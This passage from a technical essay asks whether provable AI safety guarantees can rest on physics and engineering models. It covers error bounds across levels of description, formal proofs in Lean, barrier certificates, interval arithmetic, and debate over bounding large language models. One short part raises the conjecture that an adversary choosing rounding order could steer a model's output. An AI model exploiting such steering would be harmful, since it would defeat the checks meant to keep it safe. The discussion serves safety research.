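Physicists have long made a version of Habryka's point. In "More Is Different" (1972), Philip Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that anyone could therefore reconstruct the world from them. His main example was symmetry. An ammonia molecule is a small pyramid that turns inside out about 30 billion times a second, so neither orientation is special. The laws are also practically the same for a sugar molecule and its mirror image, but a sugar molecule stays in one form. To describe large molecules, chemists need the concept of handedness, which the laws do not provide.

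Ice is another case. The laws treat all positions in space alike, but the molecules in a crystal sit in particular places. Ibrahim and colleagues had to define ice for their program, which counts molecules as frozen if their surroundings resemble a reference crystal. A defender of Byrnes can fairly answer that simulated water would freeze by itself in a long enough run and show a jump in density, even if nobody had heard of crystals. But a safety specification has to name the harmful outcome in advance, so someone must already have the right concept.

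In "The Theory of Everything" (2000), Robert Laughlin and David Pines wrote down the equation for electrons and nuclei, called it the theory of everything for daily life, and noted that nobody can solve it accurately for more than about ten particles. They described the approximations that people use instead as "art keyed to experiment". These approximations are least reliable where experiments are scarce and the behaviour has no precedent, and an adversary would try to create such situations.

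Laughlin and Pines also pointed out that some large-scale behaviour is far more exact than any calculation that starts from atoms. In a thin layer of electrons in a strong magnetic field, electrical resistance takes values set only by Planck's constant and the electron's charge. Samples with different impurities agree to better than one part in a billion. They concluded that such behaviour follows from principles of organisation at the higher level and hardly depends on microscopic details. This is encouraging for safety proofs, because an engineer could use such a regularity as an axiom without calculating the behaviour of the atoms. Mathematicians have since proved that resistance takes these values in idealised models of the electron layer, but no comparable principle determines the strength of a weld.

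### Measured parameters and safety margins

Engineers mostly determine the properties of materials and parts by testing. In his reply to Dickson, Omohundro mentions a mechanical engineering handbook with equations for gears, seals and springs, and tables of values such as the viscosity of lubricants and the fatigue loads of ball bearings. He writes that these come from "a combination of inference from fundamental physics and experimental tests", and that a better understanding of physics reduces the number of experiments needed.

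The standard formula for ball bearings shows how the two combine. It gives the life *L* that 90 per cent of bearings reach, in millions of revolutions, as

*L* = (*C*/*P*)³

where *P* is the load and *C* is a rating for the type of bearing. Mechanics explains why a heavier load shortens the life, but the exponent and the constants behind *C* come from running bearings until they failed. The formula also allows one bearing in ten to fail sooner.

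Omohundro concedes that a safety proof that uses such a parameter relies on tests as well as physical law. He sees no problem in this, because statistics can also provide guarantees. He says that one can prove limits on the probability of error from experiments alone, provided that the tests and the later use follow the same distribution.

For example, suppose an engineer wants to find a strength that at least 99 per cent of steel bars of a certain type exceed. She tests *n* randomly chosen bars and takes the strength of the weakest as her figure. The chance that none of them is among the weakest 1 per cent is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent at *n* = 299. So with 299 tests she can be 95 per cent confident in her figure, and a verifier can check the argument. But the argument holds only if the bars in the building come from the same population as the bars she tested. An adversary who tampers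 with the steelworks breaks that condition, as in Omohundro's own example of the sabotaged beam.

Habryka thinks engineers can work without exact models because they build things much stronger than their calculations require, which dampens effects they cannot model. Aircraft rules, for instance, generally require a structure to carry 1.5 times the largest load expected in service. If the tank's designer allows for 15 per cent expansion instead of 9, the tank is safe with any of the densities used above, including the measured ones.

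A margin can become part of a proof if someone shows that it is larger than the errors it has to cover. Engineers ordinarily rely instead on the fact that structures built with such margins have rarely failed, but that record covers only past loads, materials and accidents.

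## What it takes to prove that one level follows from another

The calculations that lead from atoms to ice mostly lack the proven error limits that a layered safety proof needs. In one famous case, mathematicians have proved that the equations of a flowing gas follow from the motion of colliding balls. The proof took more than a century, and it does not cover the air in a room or the water in a tank.

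### Sound steps with a stated error

Dalrymple and colleagues call an abstraction step sound if the simpler model allows everything the detailed model allows. Hardly any step in physics meets this strict standard, so a proof has to work with a tolerance. A step is sound up to an error ε if every behaviour of the detailed model lies within ε of some behaviour that the simpler model allows.

In the litre model of the tank, an open valve lets in at most 2 litres a second. Suppose a detailed model of the water in the valve allows up to 2.003 litres a second, because the pressure fluctuates. The litre model is then unsound, since it excludes inflows that can happen, but it is sound up to an error of 0.003 litres a second. The engineer can repair her proof by lowering the controller's threshold from 98 litres to 97.997.

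A claim that one level follows from another to within ε must give the size of ε, and also state which starting states it covers and for how long. It must define "within ε", because a limit on the average error across a steel plate still allows a large error at one point, and cracks start at one point. The claim must also hold for every behaviour or give the probability of the exceptions.

### How errors add up

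Let *e*(*i*) be the largest possible error in the description at level *i*. The step to the next level does two things to it. It multiplies the existing error by at most a factor *L*(*i*), and it adds an error of up to ε(*i*), which would be there even if its input were exact. So

*e*(*i*+1) ≤ *L*(*i*) · *e*(*i*) + ε(*i*)

Take three steps with *L* = 10 and ε = 10⁻⁶ each, and no error at the start:

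| Step | Error passed on from below | Error added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 3 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.11 × 10⁻⁴ |

About 90 per cent of the final error comes from the first step, because both later steps amplify it. Better proofs about the top level, which engineers know best, would hardly improve the result. With ten such steps the bound would still hold, but it would exceed 1,000 and be too large to be useful.

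The factor *L* depends on what the engineer wants to know. In the calculation of water's melting temperature, it was 4.4 K per meV of error in the energy difference between ice and liquid. If a step runs a chaotic system forward in time, *L* grows exponentially with that time. Feedback can reduce *L* below 1. For example, a controller that halves every deviation at each step keeps the total error below 2ε, however many steps follow.

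Suppose the engineer has proofs for the first and third steps but only tests for the second. She has tried 299 randomly chosen cases and seen no error above 10⁻⁶. As with the steel bars, and under the same condition, she can be 95 per cent confident that her final bound covers 99 per cent of cases. Neither the tests nor the two proofs limit the second step's error in the remaining cases. If it reaches 10⁻³ there, the final bound rises to about 10⁻², some 90 times the original. An adversary will look for those cases. If all three figures came from tests, each with 95 per cent confidence, she could be only 85 per cent confident that all of them hold.

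### From colliding balls to a flowing gas

In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert presented a list of unsolved problems, the sixth of which asked for physics to rest on axioms. In the published version he singled out the task of deriving the laws of continuous matter from the motion of atoms. The usual route has three levels. At the bottom, *N* hard balls of diameter *d* fly in straight lines and bounce off each other according to Newton's laws. In the middle is an equation that Ludwig Boltzmann introduced in 1872. It follows the density *f* of particles at each position *x* and velocity *v*:

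∂*f*/∂*t* + *v* · ∇*f* = α*Q*(*f*)

The left side describes particles in free flight. On the right, *Q* counts the particles that collisions knock into a given velocity, minus those they knock out of it, and α is the collision rate. The fluid equations, at the top, contain only the density, velocity and temperature of the gas at each point.

Boltzmann assumed that two particles about to collide are statistically independent. A collision destroys this independence, so the assumption may fail when the same particles meet again. In 1975 Oscar Lanford proved that Boltzmann's equation follows from Newton's laws, but only for a fraction of the average time between a particle's collisions. For a molecule in air, that average is about 0.14 nanoseconds. Over longer times the particles can collide again in a huge number of patterns, and *On particles and waves* (Kenig, 2026) describes analysing those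 patterns as the main obstacle to further progress. For decades, mathematicians could overcome this obstacle only for nearly empty space or for small disturbances. Fluid behaviour, the top level, appears only after a great many collisions, so Lanford's theorem covers too short a time to derive it.

Deng, Hani and Ma completed the route in *Hilbert's sixth problem* (2025). Their earlier work treated balls in unlimited space, where any group eventually flies apart and the number of collisions within it has an upper limit. The 2025 paper puts the balls in a periodic box, where a ball that leaves through one face re-enters through the opposite one, so a few balls can collide any number of times. The proof therefore has to show that long collision histories are rare. For two balls to collide twice in a row, for example, their relative velocity must point almost exactly from the box towards one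 of its repeated copies, and only a fraction of about *d*² of all velocities does so. Deng and colleagues cut more complicated histories into small pieces of this kind and bound the probability of each piece.

Their theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The particles are perfectly hard balls that obey Newton's laws, without attraction, rotation or quantum effects.
- The gas is extremely dilute. As *N* grows and *d* shrinks, the collision rate α = *Nd*² stays fixed, so the share of the box that the balls fill, which is proportional to *Nd*³ = α*d*, goes to zero.
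- The starting positions and velocities are random and independent, except that balls may not overlap.
- Boltzmann's equation has a solution that stays bounded for the whole period.

Under these conditions, the true statistics of the balls differ from Boltzmann's prediction by at most *d*^θ, where θ is a positive constant. The theorem also covers groups of balls, whose members stay almost independent of each other. To reach the fluid equations, Deng and colleagues then let the collision rate grow and use older theorems about Boltzmann's equation. A gas close to equilibrium follows the *Navier–Stokes equations*, which describe a fluid with internal friction. Other starting states lead to the *Euler equations*, which leave friction out.

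The result holds for almost all starting states. Newton's laws work equally well backwards in time, whereas in Boltzmann's equation entropy never decreases. If somebody let a gas spread through a box and then reversed every molecule's velocity, the gas would gather again where it started, contrary to Boltzmann's equation. Newton's laws allow that reversed state, so the step from them to Boltzmann's equation isn't strictly sound. But the probability that a random start produces such a state vanishes in the limit, and no attacker could set the velocities of 10²⁵ molecules one by one. This exception could be acceptable in a safety proof that stated its probability.

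Yu Deng won a Fields Medal in 2026 partly for this work, and Kenig calls it the solution of a problem that had stood for 120 years. Kenig's article is a tribute, but it also states the scope of the result as "a rarefied hard sphere gas". *Comment on "Hilbert's Sixth Problem"* (2025) objects that this is a rescaled gas instead of a true fluid, and asks for a theory that works at every density. The objection fairly describes what remains to be done, but it doesn't weaken the theorem. Mathematicians have also tried to go directly from particles to fluids without Boltzmann's equation. Kenig considers this harder, and progress so far has needed extra assumptions, such as artificial random forces on the particles.

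### The distance to real air and water

An engineer cannot simply insert the result of Deng and colleagues into her stack of levels. Their theorem lets the collision rate and the duration grow as the balls shrink, but extremely slowly. The product of the two, multiplied by a bound on the size of the solution, must stay far below

√(log |log *d*|)

with *d* measured as a fraction of the box's width. For air molecules in a box one metre wide, *d* is about 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the square root comes to less than 2. The collision rate of ordinary air in that box, in the same units, is about 3 million. For the square root to reach 3 million, the balls would have to be so small that the number of zeros after the decimal point in *d* would itself have trillions of digits. Deng and colleagues write that improving this condition seems hard with their methods.

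The theorem also gives no numerical value for θ, so the size of the error can't be calculated from it. If θ were ½, the error *d*^θ for air molecules would be about 2 × 10⁻⁵, but if it were 1/100, the error would be 0.8. A limit theorem like this proves that the error vanishes as *d* approaches zero, whereas a safety proof requires a bound on the error for molecules of the actual size.

Air meets the assumption that the gas is dilute reasonably well, since its molecules fill less than a thousandth of the space. But nitrogen and oxygen molecules consist of two atoms and store energy by rotating, which the model's hard balls cannot do. The Euler equations for hard balls therefore give a speed of sound of 374 metres a second at room temperature, about 9 per cent higher than the real value of 343. Liquid water fits the model much less well, because its molecules fill roughly 40 per cent of the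 space, constantly touch their neighbours and attract each other strongly. The theorem also assumes a periodic box, which has no walls, so it does not cover pipes, valves or tanks.

Engineers have tested the fluid equations on air and water for well over a century, and none of this casts doubt on how well they describe both. But the reasons for trusting the equations are experimental, so the ε for this step comes from measurement rather than proof.

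### Equations with open questions of their own

The theorem about the Navier–Stokes equations also assumes that they have a smooth solution, one without jumps or infinite values, for as long as the derivation must hold. This is a real restriction even for simple gas flows. Under the compressible Euler equations, a strong sound wave can steepen into a shock wave, as in a sonic boom, and the smooth solution ends when the shock forms.

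For an incompressible fluid, the Navier–Stokes equations are

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* = −∇*p* + ν∇²*u* + *F*, with ∇ · *u* = 0

where *u* is the velocity, *p* the pressure divided by the density, ν the viscosity and *F* any outside force. In the second term the flow carries itself along, which can concentrate its energy in ever smaller and faster swirls. The viscosity term spreads that energy out again. Jean Leray proved in 1934 that a smooth flow stays smooth for at least a short time, and that a rougher kind of solution exists forever. He could not show whether the smooth solution lasts, as Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work* recounts. The alternative is a *blow-up*, in which the speed becomes infinite at some point after a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for deciding whether this can happen in three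 dimensions.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, about 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof for some 88 hours, and the blow-up needs a smooth outside force. OpenAI published the proof as a paper and as a file for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the proof, subject to further scrutiny. Two weeks later, mathematicians told NPR that they believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but very hard to learn from (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026).

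So the claim has informal support from outside experts but no official recognition. Clay's rules require publication and two years of general acceptance before it can award the prize. *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026) reports that many experts also regard the outside force as a loophole in the wording of the problem. They wanted to know what a fluid does without an outside force.

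On 20 November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, claimed a blow-up without any force. Their Lean proof has about 600,000 lines, as Faisal reports, but it assumes that a particular numerical profile exists. They have not published the file meant to establish this, only a code that will later let others check that the file has not changed. Five days after the announcement, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* noted that the file was still missing and that nobody outside the team had reported checking the formal statement. Even if Lean has accepted every line, without the file the proof shows only that a blow-up follows if the profile exists.

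Neither kind of blow-up would happen in real water. Long before its speed became infinite, the water would approach the speed of sound, about 1,500 metres a second, and stop behaving as an incompressible fluid. The swirl would also shrink towards the size of molecules, where a continuous description makes no sense. The equations are an effective theory, and a blow-up falls outside the conditions in which they are accurate.

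For a safety proof, the engineer must therefore prove that the equations have a well-behaved solution for her own flow for as long as the device runs, because she cannot assume that they always do. Mathematicians have long been able to prove this for flows that are slow or viscous enough. They have no general method for fast, turbulent flows, and if the September proof is right, no theorem can guarantee smoothness for every starting state and every smooth force.

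### Physics and chemistry in Lean

Lean is a *proof assistant*. Its users write definitions, assumptions and a theorem in a formal language, and a small core program checks that each step of the proof follows. Mathlib, its main library, contains most of an undergraduate course in mathematics and some research topics. Physicists and chemists have begun to build on it.

Tyler Josephson's group at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, formalized two standard theories of how gases stick to surfaces. In Irving Langmuir's theory, molecules land on free sites at a rate *k*ₐ*P*(1 − θ), where *P* is the pressure and θ now stands for the share of occupied sites. They leave at a rate *k*_dθ. In equilibrium the two rates are equal, which gives

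θ = *KP*/(1 + *KP*), with *K* = *k*ₐ/*k*_d

A chemistry student can do this in two lines, but Lean does not accept them without the condition that *k*_d is not zero. If *k*_d is zero, molecules never leave, so the surface fills completely and θ is 1. But Lean's library defines division by zero to give zero, so the formula would yield an empty surface. Working in Lean, the group repeatedly had to write down mathematical conditions that the original papers had left out.

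Langmuir also assumed that all sites are alike, that each holds one molecule, and that neighbouring molecules do not affect each other. Many real surfaces do not satisfy all of these assumptions. Lean still accepts the derivation, because the theorem includes the assumptions and Lean cannot test them against a real surface.

A larger project, PhysLean, began in 2024 under the physicist Joseph Tooby-Smith. It contains Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, the quantum theory of a vibrating particle and some of the mathematics used in quantum field theory. In 2026 Tooby-Smith reported that he had found an error in a widely cited 2006 paper while formalizing a model with two Higgs fields. This shows a benefit of formalization, since specialists had been reading the derivation for two decades. Josephson's group has also written a program in Lean that calculates the energy of simple molecules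 in a simulation box. The proofs about the program assume exact real numbers, but it runs with rounded ones, so rounding is another abstraction step that introduces its own error.

Most of this work stays within one level of description. It makes derivations inside a theory reliable, but it doesn't supply the error bounds that connect the Core Theory to a material, because in most cases nobody has a proof of those bounds to formalize.

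Lean can also accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem, because it checks only that the proof establishes the theorem as written, as Hindustan Times points out. A person still has to compare the formal statement with the intended one. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib did this in November for another proof by Alpöge, of the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers, and certified both the statement and the proof. Mathematicians can settle such a question among themselves because the hypothesis is entirely about numbers, but somebody has to test steel to find out whether a formal statement about it is true.

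Contradictory assumptions are another danger, because any statement can be proved from a contradiction. Suppose one engineer writes into the tank model that the valve passes at least 1 litre a second when open, and a colleague adds elsewhere that it never passes more than half a litre a second. If the valve is also open at some moment in the model, Lean will accept a proof that the tank never overflows and a proof that it always does. Such conflicts may be hard to spot in a library with thousands of assumptions from different fields. One safeguard is to construct an example that satisfies all the assumptions at once, which Lean can check.

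### Codifying the engineering disciplines

Omohundro wants to extend this work to engineering as a whole. In his reply to Dickson he wrote that many disciplines were already putting their basic models into proof assistants, citing the chemists' work as an example. Goldhaber and Omohundro propose a formal model of mechanical engineering that captures everything today's engineers use in their designs. They also want reusable libraries of safety specifications, and translators between proof languages so that a Dafny programmer could use a theorem from Lean. They expect AI to do much of the work by *autoformalization*, the automatic translation of ordinary documents into formal language.

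The speed of AI mathematics in 2026 makes the work of deriving one level from another look less daunting than it once did. A formal handbook would also be useful even if its formulas weren't derived from physics. For instance, it could state the life formula for ball bearings together with its conditions (the range of loads, the lubrication, the share of bearings that fail early), and a design that violated one of them would fail the check.

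Choosing the right definitions may take longer than writing the proofs. Commenting on Goldhaber and Omohundro's post, Wei Dai, who has worked on provable security in cryptography, recalls that cryptographers needed decades to define concepts that seem much simpler. Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet that nobody would soon complete another of the listed projects, a formal library of machine-learning methods with useful bounds on their behaviour. His reason was that graphics processors can give different results for the same calculation and use several formats for rounded numbers. If such details prevent proofs about computers, which people design to be predictable, proofs about welds and gearboxes are unlikely to be easier.

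In August 2024, Omohundro asked an online group which points he should explain in a planned document on these ideas (*Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics*). Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, replied that people can only prove things about a formal model, and that every model is wrong to some extent. It was therefore unclear to him "what the seeming 'guarantee' actually guarantees".

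The rule for stacked errors gives a partial answer. If every step has a proved ε and the lowest level describes the device to within *e*(0), the device's behaviour is guaranteed to differ from the engineer's model by at most the final error. That is much stronger than a proof about a model alone. But *e*(0) is the error between a description and a physical object, so it can only be found by measurement. A formal handbook of engineering would depend on many more measured values, one for every material property that nobody can derive. Heitzig's objection therefore holds against any guarantee that omits these values, but is much weaker against one that lists them with their uncertainties.

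Heitzig also doubted that probabilities suit human behaviour or unique events such as existential catastrophes, and suggested reasoning from the worst case. The stacking rule already does this, since *L* and ε are the largest amplification and the largest error in any case covered. But a worst-case rule cannot directly use a theorem like that of Deng and colleagues, which holds only for almost all starting states. The engineer would have to track the probability of the exceptions separately through every later step, and justify that probability even if someone can influence how the system starts.

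## Proving bounds instead of predictions

Since nobody can run the laws forward for a real device, Omohundro wants safety proofs to rest on limits that the device cannot pass.

### A mass on a spring

His example is a harmonic oscillator, such as a mass on a spring. Suppose a mass *m* of 1 kg slides without friction on a spring of stiffness *k* = 100 newtons per metre. Somebody pulls it 0.1 metres from its rest position and lets go. Its position *x* then obeys

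*m* d²*x*/d*t*² = −*kx*

One could simulate this, but it is easier to look at the total energy, *E* = ½*mv*² + ½*kx*², where *v* is the velocity. Its rate of change is

d*E*/d*t* = *v*(*m* d*v*/d*t* + *kx*) = *v*(−*kx* + *kx*) = 0

so the energy stays what it was at release, ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5 joules. The energy of motion cannot exceed the total, so ½*v*² ≤ 0.5 and the mass never moves faster than 1 metre a second. By the same reasoning it never gets further than 0.1 metres from its rest position. Both limits hold for a century as well as for a second, although nobody has worked out where the mass is at any moment. Real friction does no harm to the argument. It only removes energy, so the engineer does not even need to know how strong it is.

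Suppose someone strikes the mass and adds another 0.5 joules. The total is then 1 joule, and the mass can reach √2, or about 1.41, metres a second. Energy is still conserved, but the bound assumed that no energy enters from outside. That is a claim about the oscillator's surroundings, and no law of physics guarantees it. A small force can also violate the assumption. Without friction, a force that alternates in time with the motion and never exceeds 0.1 newtons, roughly the weight of a 10-gram coin, doubles the original top speed in 20 seconds.

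The engineer can still prove a speed limit if she can show that at most *W* joules ever enter the system. The 1 kg mass can then move no faster than √(1 + 2*W*) metres a second. But *W* depends on who can reach the spring and what they could use to add energy.

### Invariants and barrier certificates

An *invariant* is a property that stays true however the modelled system evolves. For example, the undisturbed oscillator's energy stays constant, and the controlled tank never holds more than 100 litres. But physics has only a few conserved quantities, and most safety questions are about other quantities, such as a car's distance from the kerb.

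Prajna and Jadbabaie, in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, look for an artificial quantity that does the work energy does for the oscillator. Their *barrier certificate* is a function *B* that assigns a number to every state *x* of the system. If the system moves according to d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*, *d*), where *d* is a disturbance from outside, three conditions make it a proof of safety:

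1. *B*(*x*) ≤ 0 in every starting state.
2. *B*(*x*) > 0 in every unsafe state.
3. *B* never increases as the system moves, so (∂*B*/∂*x*) · *f*(*x*, *d*) ≤ 0 for every state and every disturbance in the model.

If a quantity is positive in every unsafe state, starts at zero or below, and never rises, the system cannot reach an unsafe state. For the oscillator, let the unsafe states be those with a speed above 1 metre a second, and let *B* = *E* − 0.5. *B* is 0 at release and positive at any unsafe speed. With a friction force of −*cv*, *B* changes at the rate −*cv*², which is never positive. The proof holds for every strength of friction, even one that varies over time.

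The third condition is stricter than necessary, since *B* could rise and fall harmlessly while it stays well below zero. Prajna and Jadbabaie therefore also state a weaker version, in which *B* must not increase at states where it equals zero. This version is wrong as stated, as a simple example shows. Suppose *x* starts at −1 and grows by 1 per second, every *x* from 1 upwards is unsafe, and *B* = *x*³. The first two conditions hold. The weaker third condition also holds, because *B* equals zero only at *x* = 0, where its rate of change, 3*x*², is zero. But *x* reaches the unsafe value 1 after two seconds. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (2023) avoids this problem by requiring *B* to strictly decrease wherever it equals zero. A proof assistant would have rejected the original argument at the step concluding that *B* cannot become positive.

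Finding a certificate is usually the hard part. *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) notes that for systems that move in discrete steps, a certificate exists exactly when the system is safe. For any safe system, setting *B* to 0 on every state the system can reach and to 1 everywhere else gives a certificate, but writing that function down requires knowing which states are reachable.

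For models made of polynomials, Prajna and Jadbabaie use a computer to search for a *B* whose conditions reduce to sums of squares. For example, *x*² − 2*x* + 2 equals (*x* − 1)² + 1, which anyone can check by multiplying out, so it can never be negative. For polynomials of fixed degree, the amount of computation grows as a power of the number of variables rather than exponentially. The method also handles systems that switch between modes, such as a valve that opens and shuts, by using one function for each mode.

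Later work made certificates more flexible. *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* uses them to prove an upper bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state when disturbances are random. *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* pairs an unverified controller with a simple backup that provably keeps the system safe if it takes over anywhere in a certain region. The backup takes over if the unverified controller might carry the system out of that region before the next decision. Such a design requires a model of the physical system, such as the water tank pump in one of the paper's two test cases, but no understanding of the unverified controller.

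### Enclosures and interval arithmetic

When no certificate turns up, the engineer can compute an enclosure step by step. The simplest kind stores a lower and an upper limit for each quantity, and *interval arithmetic* calculates with these limits:

[*a*, *b*] + [*c*, *d*] = [*a* + *c*, *b* + *d*]

[*a*, *b*] − [*c*, *d*] = [*a* − *d*, *b* − *c*]

If a tank holds between 50 and 52 litres and loses between 1 and 3, it then holds between 47 and 51. The proof succeeds if no interval overlaps the unsafe region.

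Omohundro himself shows how this can go wrong. If *x* lies somewhere in [0, 1], then *x* − *x* is 0, but the rule gives the correct but uselessly wide bound [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1], because it treats the two occurrences of *x* as if they could differ.

This loss of precision can accumulate over time. Suppose the engineer knows the oscillator's starting position to within 1 millimetre and its velocity to within 1 centimetre a second. A program moves these intervals forward a hundredth of a second at a time, using the exact solution of the equation for each step. The position and velocity after a step depend on each other, but the program stores them as separate intervals without recording that dependence, so the intervals widen by about 9.5 per cent per step. After one second the program can guarantee only that the mass is within 8.6 metres of its predicted position. Energy conservation,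 applied to the same starting data, guarantees that the mass stays within 10.1 centimetres of its rest position forever.

One remedy is for the program to split [0, 1] into 1,000 pieces, so that the answer for each piece is off by at most 0.001. *Branch and bound* reduces computation by splitting only where the result is still too loose to settle the question. But with ten variables, cutting each into 1,000 pieces produces 10³⁰ boxes.

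Tracking how quantities depend on each other works better here. *Affine arithmetic* writes *x* as 0.5 + 0.5*e*, where *e* is an unknown number between −1 and 1, and subtracting this from itself gives exactly 0. It also removes the runaway growth for the oscillator, apart from rounding. Products such as *x*² don't fit this form, so the program has to add a new unknown to cover the remainder. *Taylor models* also keep higher powers of the unknowns, which takes more computing time.

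Omohundro regards all these as implementation choices and expects advanced AI theorem provers to find accurate bounds. He is right about *x* − *x*, where the method causes the looseness. In a chaotic system, however, the possible states themselves spread out, and no method can prove bounds narrower than their actual range.

### Do bounds on complex systems become vacuous?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued this point in the comments under Goldhaber and Omohundro's post. He expects that intervals passed through a language model with 405 billion parameters, running on numbers rounded to 8 bits, would grow until they yield only a *vacuous bound*, one that is true but too loose to exclude the harm in question. He says intervals already grow very wide for tiny networks on toy tasks, although the cause there is imperfections in the networks' weights, not rounding.

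Research on small networks helps explain why a bound can be loose. According to *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), a proof about a network in effect sets every part that nobody has explained to the values that make performance worst. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) argues that a bound is generally vacuous unless it draws on an account of the network's inner mechanism. A loose bound may therefore reflect missing understanding, which a faster theorem prover would not automatically provide.

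Omohundro responded to Hatfield-Dodds's point about inconsistent graphics processors by saying that a proof only has to bound the possible results, and that number formats have precise definitions. Some processors guarantee functions like the sine only up to the last digit, which he called an annoyance for formalization but not a real problem.

Rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its terms. On a computer that keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101. Greenblatt believes that an adversary who could choose the order of addition throughout a large model could steer its output dangerously. If so, the claim that the model is safe under every order is false, and no proof technique can establish it, even with tighter intervals. He would instead assume that rounding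 errors behave as if they were random.

He did not demonstrate such steering, so this remains a conjecture, but worst cases do differ from ordinary ones. *TAO* (2025) calculates worst-case limits on rounding errors in neural networks and finds that the differences between actual devices are often orders of magnitude smaller, because positive and negative errors cancel. It therefore supplements the limits with thresholds calibrated on representative inputs. These thresholds are sensible only when no adversary can influence the errors.

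Hatfield-Dodds makes a broader objection, calling it "risible" to claim that enclosures of this kind can be both sound and non-vacuous. He complains that advocates cite well-understood, closed settings when they argue that proofs are feasible, but current or near-future AI when they argue that proofs are important. His dismissal of such enclosures is too strong if it covers all systems, since the oscillator has a perfectly tight one. But Omohundro's examples don't refute it for language models or for robots in a busy street.

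Omohundro concedes much of this, writing that it may not be fruitful to bound complex networks such as transformers, the type behind today's language models. Rather than bound the AI itself, he would require it to produce a program, a control policy or a simple network for the task, together with a proof that this product is safe. An AI that cannot do so, he writes, "has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting". Greenblatt thinks that requiring this for every potentially dangerous application would almost certainly be "cripplingly uncompetitive".

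Omohundro's answer works well for a pump controller, where a short program can do the whole job. It helps less with a delivery robot because, even if the robot's program is short, the proof needs bounds on everything that might happen on the street. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many valuable tasks take place in surroundings that people can bound, and none of the participants offered an estimate.

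### What general laws give on their own

A law that holds for every device might avoid the trouble of modelling. Consider a drone that weighs 2 kg and carries a 100 watt-hour battery, which stores 360,000 joules. If all of this energy went into motion, the speed would be

*v* = √(2 × 360,000 / 2) = 600 metres a second

or about 1.75 times the speed of sound. Real drones of this size manage a few dozen metres a second, so the limit is true but nearly worthless to someone who wants to protect an airport.

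Even this figure depends on more than energy conservation, which does not rule out releasing all the energy in the drone's mass, about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ joules. We have to know about the battery to say that only 360,000 joules are available. The calculation also assumes still air, a start from the ground, and a drone that stays in one piece. A 20-gram fragment that received all the battery's energy would fly off at 6,000 metres a second.

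A useful limit needs a model of the motors and of air resistance. Suppose tests show that the motors deliver at most 500 watts and that the drag is at least ½ρ*Kv*², where ρ is the density of air, 1.2 kg per cubic metre, and the drag area *K* is 0.02 square metres. Drag then consumes at least 0.012*v*³ watts, while gravity adds at most 19.6*v* watts in a vertical dive. The drone's energy of motion therefore grows at a rate of at most

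500 + 19.6*v* − 0.012*v*³ watts

This is negative above roughly 50 metres a second. A drone that starts below that speed can never exceed it, for the same reason that a system cannot cross the zero line of a barrier certificate.

| What the engineer assumes | Highest speed (m/s) | Furthest distance in 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing outruns light | 300,000,000 | 3 million km |
| 360,000 joules available, start from the ground, still air | 600 | 6 km |
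| Also the measured motor power and drag | 50 | 500 m |
| Also level flight | 35 | 350 m |

The model's limits are fairly insensitive to errors in its inputs. If the true drag area were 20 per cent smaller, for example, the limit for level flight would rise only from 35 to 37 metres a second. But wind can add its own speed to every limit except the speed of light. Thin air at high altitude also reduces drag, and an owner can fit stronger motors. The figures that made the limit useful came from testing, much like the constants in the ball-bearing formula, and they apply only to drones similar to those tested.

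### Measuring distance by the speed of light

General laws are more useful for proofs when the specification is about the quantity they limit and ordinary behaviour already comes close to that limit. For example, no signal can travel faster than the speed of light in a vacuum, *c*, and radio signals in air travel at almost exactly that speed. A device can use this to prove that another device is nearby.

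Many cars unlock when they detect the owner's key within a few metres. Thieves defeat this with two radio relays, one beside the car and one at the front door, which pass messages to and from the key inside the house. Encryption does not help, because the messages are genuine. In 1993 the cryptographers Stefan Brands and David Chaum proposed *distance bounding*, in which the car times the reply. If a reply arrives a time *t* after the question, the key's distance *D* satisfies

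*D* ≤ *ct*/2

If a reply arrives after 20 nanoseconds, the key is within 3 metres. A reply from 30 metres away takes at least 200 nanoseconds, whatever equipment the thieves use.

The car must also make sure that nobody answers early. In a version that Gerhard Hancke and Markus Kuhn published in 2005, the car and the key share a secret. They exchange fresh random numbers, and each computes the same two lists of random-looking bits from these numbers and the secret. The car then sends a 0 or a 1, chosen at random, and the key immediately answers with the next bit from the corresponding list. Thieves can query the distant key ahead of time, but they have to guess which bit the car will send. Half the time they guess right and obtain the correct answer. Otherwise they must guess the answer too, which succeeds half the time, so they pass each round with probability ¾. Their chance of passing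 64 rounds is (¾)⁶⁴, or about one in 100 million.

This is a real guarantee from a fundamental law, but it has other assumptions too:

- The car's clock is accurate and out of the thieves' reach. An error of 1 nanosecond shifts the limit by 15 centimetres.
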